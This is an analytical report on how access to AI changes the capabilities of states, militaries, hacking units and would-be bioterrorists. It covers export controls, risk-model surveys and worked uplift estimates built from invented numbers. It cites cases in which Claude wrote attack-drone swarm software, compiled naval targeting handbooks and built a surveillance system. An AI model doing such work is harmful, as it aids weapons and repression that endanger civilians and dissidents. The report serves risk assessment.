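Turkey spends far less on AI but has its own arms industry. It developed armed drones after the United States declined to sell it any, and Azerbaijan used one model, the TB2, to great effect in 2020. Canada then stopped supplying the TB2's targeting cameras, and the Turkish company Aselsan provided a replacement. A state that makes most of a weapon itself can often replace a part that a supplier withdraws, whereas a state that buys the finished product may have to stop using it.

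Turkey is therefore well placed to add machine vision to weapons it already makes and exports. There is little public evidence of how well this works. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a small drone programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether any of these drones had chosen a target by itself. Turkey's existing factories and customers are stronger grounds for expecting a gain than its advertising.

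### Iran

Iran builds missiles and drones in large numbers. It cannot legally buy American AI services, but some Iranians use them anyway. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude collect public information on American naval forces in the region and recommend targets. The results included handbooks for identifying ships and tracking their positions, a list of personnel named in the captions of military photographs, and a catalogue of known flaws in ships' communications equipment.

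Iran's intelligence services could have done this without AI, since all the information was public. AI probably saved them labour and time. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack. The handbooks would help more with planning than with aiming. A warship moving at 20 knots can be 120 nautical miles away six hours after someone photographs it, so a missile crew would still need a radar, drone or satellite to find it.

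The evidence of use inside Iran is more extensive. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit, part of an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, used Claude to analyse more than 155,000 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other relied on Claude for software engineering and built tools for collecting people's identities online. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but complied with many of the requests for the software.

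Nobody knows how many people the organisation would have profiled without Claude. Even so, Iran has probably gained more against its own dissidents than against the US Navy. Its security agencies already had case files and the power to arrest people, so software was a larger part of what they still needed. A dissident can also do much less than a navy to counter a new tool.

### Two Russian users of Claude

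The people in Anthropic's two Russian weapons cases started with more skill than most armed groups have. In one case, a small team, probably freelancers with links to a regional university, set out in May 2026 to build software for a swarm of attack drones. They used Claude to write most of it, including the programs that let the drones coordinate and steer to a target. They trained a separate machine-vision model on Ukrainian combat footage from the internet. A small language model on board each drone was to choose whether to attack, observe or return, without human approval.

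This design used three kinds of AI, but none of the drones needed a frontier model to fly. Claude did the engineers' work, and the finished drone would have run on much smaller models. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report a flight. The team claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not confirm. Like the missile cell in Yemen, its members already had the hardware and the skill to use it, so the case is good evidence only that a frontier model lets a few competent engineers attempt the work of a larger team.

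In the other case, someone claiming to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for foreign suppliers and intermediaries, write enquiries that hid who the customer was, and prepare tender documents. The goods included German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and several thousand solar wafers made for use in space. Automated agents then collected prices for about 40 items per tender, work a clerk would otherwise have done.

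A model cannot supply materials, but this user's case shows that it can make the search for them easier. Each request looked like ordinary business, so the company found it hard to recognise. Anthropic does not say how many of the goods reached Russia. Easier paperwork does not help if the supplier refuses to ship. The user already had customers, contacts in China and experience of Russian tenders.

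### What a supplier can do to its customer

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe two powers of a state at the centre of a network. Such a state can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Woodward and Rogoyski apply both to AI and add a third, the power to set conditions.

- Washington used the power to cut others off with its export order of June 2026.
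- Anthropic's reports on Iran and Russia exist because the company could examine what those users typed. It passed information about the naval targeting to government authorities. A friendly state's defence ministry that uses a foreign hosted model exposes its plans in the same way unless its contract and technical controls prevent it.
- The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology.

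A supplier has much less power over software that a customer has already built. In Mali, one Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used the model to do most of the engineering on a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system runs on local models, so when Anthropic banned the account, the design work stopped but the surveillance could continue. Losing access to a foreign model delays the next version of a tool if the state only used the model to build it, but stops the work if the tool needs the model every time it runs. An assessor should therefore find out how the state uses the model.

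### Whether to build, buy or download

The June order intensified the debate over what dependent states should do. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, although the United States was an ally and might never have denied it access to GPS.

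| Option | Approximate cost | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, and $3–5 billion for the computing cluster | No foreign government controls the model | The cost of keeping up rises every year |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model | Local languages and specialist work | Someone else has to publish the original |
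| Run open-weight models on national machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Secret work, and a reserve if other access fails | A lag of months, and imported chips |
| Buy a hosted model | Usage fees | The strongest ability on sale, at once | The supplier can withdraw it, watch its use or set conditions |

The case for a state building its own model rests partly on falling costs. Better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that costs *C* to train today should therefore cost *C* × 2^(−*t*/8) to match after *t* months, before any saving from cheaper chips. A $1 billion model would cost about $125 million to match in two years. But the best open-weight models trail those on sale by only months, so a state that waited two years to build could have downloaded an equally good model for free much earlier.

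Bego (2026) makes a stronger case for national investment in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. She argues that high defence spending could help smaller countries' AI industries grow, as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley. If investors lose patience with expensive frontier models, the advantage could go to countries that apply cheaper ones well. Her argument supports spending on applications more than on a national rival to Claude. She does not assess how useful the products are in battle.

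National programmes also reduce foreign dependence less than their names suggest. About 70 per cent of the projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A group of British companies is building a national model on Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a single frontier training cluster.

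Open-weight models also have a political weakness, because the strongest are Chinese and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A government that has stored the weights and can run them would keep its current model, but that model would gradually fall behind newer ones.

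Most dependent states would do best with a mixture of hosted and local models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two hosted suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and an open-weight model on national machines, with staff regularly practising the switch to it. This costs more than one subscription but far less than training a frontier model. A poor state that cannot afford all of it should probably give up the second subscription before the local model, because one government's order can cut off both subscriptions if the suppliers are in the same country. Building a national model makes most sense for languages that the large companies neglect, as with India's Sarvam models.

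None of these options would give a state machine vision like Ukraine's, which depends more on labelled pictures of real equipment than on a large model. Ukraine has begun to share its collection and now sets the conditions itself. Up to 12 British companies may train models on the Avengers data, but they cannot download it and must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army. Germany will be able to use and adapt DELTA without seeing Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, describes a secure "Dataroom", set up with Palantir, where Ukrainian firms train and check their algorithms. A state without a frontier laboratory can therefore bargain with those that have more money and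 better models, provided it holds data that they cannot collect themselves.

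## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Test results, history and field reports each cover part of the path from access to operational capability, and an assessor has to combine them by judgement. Researchers have tried several methods for particular threats, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that the field has no agreed best one. Engineers can calculate the risk of a reactor accident because they can specify most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI model used in open-ended settings.

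### Estimates for epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000).

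The experts also thought precautions would reduce the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. With strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the median estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

The main weakness is that the experts were guessing about an event with almost no precedent. Most also expected AI to reach the virologists' score after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the risk had risen fivefold by then. Yet in the laboratory trial that began two months later, the newest models did not measurably help novices complete the core tasks. The experts may have assumed that a model with that score would be more useful in a laboratory than it is.

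*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates bioterrorism risk from six factors, ranging from the number of people with the means and intent to attack to the number an epidemic would kill. It draws on past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of attack planning also found a significant gain, the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, which the paper equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

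On those figures, the average epidemic would kill about 2 million people (10,000 ÷ 0.005). If the average were 200,000 instead, the result would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. The death toll is the least certain input because nobody has observed such an attack.

### Estimates for cyber misuse

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and described one in detail, in which criminal gangs lock the files of small and medium-sized firms and demand a ransom. The researchers assume that before AI, 10 gangs each made 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has nine steps that can fail, each with a 50 to 90 per cent chance of success, which gives an attempt a 6.4 per cent chance of success overall. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million.

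10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The researchers then checked the income these inputs implied for the criminals. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs, which they found plausible. An assessor can run a similar check on an armed group. If the assumed number of raids implies more dead fighters than the group has members, one of the inputs is wrong.

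With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine models. It fell for top-level state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, because the estimators thought AI tools would slow or mislead such skilled attackers. For the ransomware model above, the range with AI was $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

The main weakness is the source of the estimates. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one risk model, and language models simulating experts did so in the other eight. Where both made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The risk models leave out any response by defenders.

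A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guessed that asking experts to estimate an outcome directly would work better than building the estimate up from steps. Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, such as NotPetya, which they estimate did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. They concluded that the hardest step is developing an exceptionally powerful exploit, and asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one alone within three months. Their step-by-step model gave $1–10 billion of extra damage a year, and their direct estimates of the risk rose roughly three- to fivefold.

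Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of their survey. The median expert expected such AI in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. By July 2026, Halstead and Righetti considered both dates conservative because Claude Mythos Preview had made dramatic progress at writing exploits.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a broader survey from May and June 2026. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly, and to $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Both scenarios include AI, so the 52 per cent difference between them measures the effect of faster progress, not uplift. The same panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Its members were most often thinking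 of infrastructure errors and cyber attacks, so the figure is a poor forecast of terrorism.

### Judging direction only

Kempkey and colleagues' grades for terrorism show only direction. This avoids false precision where evidence is thin, but an assessor cannot subtract the defenders' gain from a grade. The researchers have moderate confidence in their judgements about AI-assisted planning and skills learned in war zones, but low confidence in those about coordination between groups. They also warn that the spread of AI drives several of their pathways, so adding the pathways together could count it twice.

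### An insurgency improving familiar attacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* labels its cyber figures as the author's own assumptions, which should not be used for real decisions without independent checks. The same warning applies to the four estimates below, in which every number is invented unless the text names a source. "Low" means the value that gives the actor the smallest gain. The low result combines all the low values and the high result combines all the high ones, so both are improbable.

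An insurgency raids army posts 40 times a year, and 12 of the raids succeed. Like Boko Haram, it lets only a few trained people use chatbots, so it uses AI for only some of the raids.

| Invented input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: raids planned with AI | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Task uplift: planning failures that AI prevents | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Conversion: failures that come from bad planning | 20% | 40% | 60% |
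| Opponent: cut in successes from the army's response | 20% | 10% | 0% |

With the middle values, AI turns 28 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.7 failures into successes, which raises the total from 12 to 13.7. The army's response then reduces the total to 13.7 × 0.9 = 12.3, so the relative gain is 0.3 successful raids a year. The range is 9.7 to 18.3 successes.

The estimate is most sensitive to the army's response. Changing that input alone raises the total from 10.9 to 13.7 successful raids, while changing any other input in the table shifts it by about 2 raids or less. This is because the army's response affects all the group's successes, including the 12 it would have had anyway, while the other inputs affect only the extra 1.7.

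The table holds the number of raids constant, but a group that learns to send 20 fighters instead of 200 might raid more often. A quarter more raids would raise the middle result from 12.3 to 15.4, a bigger change than any input in the table produces. Trials of how well people do a task cannot measure whether a group would raid more often.

### A sanctioned state's hacking unit

The unit attempts 300 intrusions a year and succeeds in 10 per cent of them, or 30. It can almost certainly download an open-weight model, but that model is six to seven months behind the best models in hacking. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security task the best models can reliably finish was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the best models can reliably finish tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long as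 the open-weight model can. Commey adds that a model good enough to find software flaws may still be no substitute for one that can carry out a whole intrusion.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the best available trial of task uplift. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers assigned simulated attacks to 157 people and gave half of the participants AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical training. Among participants who finished an attack, those with technical training were 1.4 times faster with AI and novices were 2.2 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Models have improved a great deal since,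 so the table uses 1.4 as the low value.

| Input (invented, except 1.4) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task uplift: speed-up of the work AI can do | 1.4 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Conversion: share of the unit's work this covers | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Success rate with AI | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Opponent: cut in successes from better defence | 30% | 20% | 10% |

If the staff use the time they save to make more attempts, the earlier formula for speeding up part of a project gives 300 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 500 attempts. Twelve per cent of these, or 60, would succeed against unchanged defences, and 48 would succeed against better ones. The relative gain is 18 intrusions a year, and the range for total intrusions is 24 to 113.

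The estimate depends most on the share of the work that AI can speed up, which moves it between 39 and 62 intrusions, although the speed-up and the success rate matter nearly as much. Varying how much defence improves moves it only between 42 and 54. Unlike the insurgency, the unit doubles its output before defenders respond, so its own inputs matter more. An assessor would therefore learn a lot from how the staff spend their time. If the unit steals money, the number of intrusions is a poor measure of its gain, because one very large theft can outweigh all the others.

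### A mid-sized army's intelligence work

An army has ten brigades. In each, analysts finish 20 reports a day on enemy positions, and patrols and drones could follow up 25. Half the reports are still accurate when someone follows them up, so the army gets 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100 useful reports a day.

| Invented input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: brigades using AI | 2 | 5 | 8 |
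| Task uplift: increase in analysts' output | 1.5 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Conversion: reports a brigade can follow up | 22 | 25 | 30 |
| Opponent: reports still accurate after the enemy responds | 40% | 45% | 50% |

In the middle case, analysts with AI finish 60 reports a day, but their brigade can follow up only 25. Five brigades follow up 25 each and five follow up 20 each, so the army follows up 225. Because the enemy moves more often and uses more decoys, 45 per cent of these, or about 101, are accurate. The range is 82 to 140.

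The result is the same across the whole range of analyst speeds, because even the low value gives 30 reports per brigade, as many as the best-equipped brigade in the table can follow up. The result varies most with the enemy's response (90 to 113), followed by the number of reports a brigade can follow up (95 to 113). Extra drones or patrols would help this army more than a better model. The calculation leaves out one benefit of speed, which is that a report is more likely to be accurate if it arrives sooner.

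If the army rents its model, a suspension like the one in June 2026 would remove about 5 per cent of a year's extra reports. The loss would be much more serious during a battle.

### A group seeking mass-casualty weapons

The last line of the table below describes a group with a 0.01 per cent chance each year of carrying out an attack that kills 100,000 people, which gives an expected toll of 10 deaths a year. AI raises the chance to 0.05 per cent, and screening and police work then halve it.

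| Actor and result | Before AI | With AI, opponent unchanged | With AI, opponent responds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgency: successful raids a year | 12 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 9.7–18.3 |
| Hacking unit: intrusions a year | 30 | 60 | 48 | 24–113 |
| Army: useful reports a day | 100 | 113 | 101 | 82–140 |
| Mass-casualty group: expected deaths a year | 10 | 50 | 25 | 0.2–5,000 |

The group's fivefold rise before anyone responds is the largest in the table, but the danger also depends on the underlying chance and the harm. The result depends most on the harm. The middle estimate of 25 deaths a year falls to 2.5 if an attack kills 10,000 people, and rises to 500 if it kills the 2 million that GovAI's figures imply. The full range also covers a chance with AI of 0.01 to 0.25 per cent, and screening and police work that prevent between none and 80 per cent of attacks.

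Such an estimate can be corrected only very slowly from experience. The chance of a decade without an attack is 99.9 per cent if the yearly chance of one is 0.01 per cent, and 99.5 per cent if it is 0.05 per cent, so ten quiet years would hardly favour either figure. An assessor should report the chance of an attack and the possible harm separately, along with the number of groups attempting one.

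### Common errors and their signs

- Counting a test score as a capability. The sign is an estimate that rises when a new model tops a benchmark, although nobody has learned anything new about the actor.
- Ignoring the baseline. The sign is a figure for what happens with AI and none for what would have happened without it. In the FBI forecasts, losses more than double by 2031 even if AI progresses slowly, so someone who credited the whole rise to $70 billion to rapid progress would overstate its effect about twofold.
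- Taking history as a fixed limit. The sign is an argument that would give the same answer whatever AI could do. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report that a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would need to cause 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyber attack on record. That is a good reason to start with a low probability, but an assessor should revisit it as models improve. AISI's February estimate of how fast hacking ability doubles was nearly twice as fast as the one it had made three months earlier.
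- Ignoring defenders. The sign is an estimate that stays the same when the assessor imagines a stronger opponent.
- Treating one incident as a trend. The sign is a conclusion that collapses without a single case, or several news stories that all rely on the same company's report.
- Counting one cause twice. The sign is two inputs that would both fall if one assumption, such as the release of a strong open-weight model, proved wrong.

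### Observations that should change an estimate

| Observation | Change to the estimate | Input it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated success against an alert opponent | Raise | Success after the opponent responds |
| A training unit that keeps working after its first instructors leave | Raise | Share of the work done with AI |
| More attempts with the same number of people | Raise | Attempts |
| Similar actors without AI improve just as fast | Lower | Uplift over the baseline |
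| The opponent restores the old success rate within months | Lower | Relative gain |
| Members stop using the tool after the first few weeks | Lower | Access and adoption |

A single success should change an estimate very little. The insurgency above already won 30 per cent of its raids, so one victory is ordinary. If its success rate had not changed, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of winning at least five of its next six raids. Such a run would be strong evidence that its chance of winning had improved, although the cause might be better spies or a weaker garrison instead of AI. An assessor can look for the cause by comparing raids the group planned with and without AI.

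Losing access to a model provides a rare test of how much it added. Organisations that relied on Claude Fable 5 could compare their output during the nineteen days of the June suspension with their output before and after. A drop would show that the model was contributing and that the organisation depended on it. If output held steady, the organisation may have kept its gain by switching to another model or using tools it had already built, as the missile cell in Yemen could after Anthropic banned it, or the model may never have added much. Records from before the organisation first used AI can distinguish between these explanations, because a retained gain should still appear as an improvement on those earlier results.
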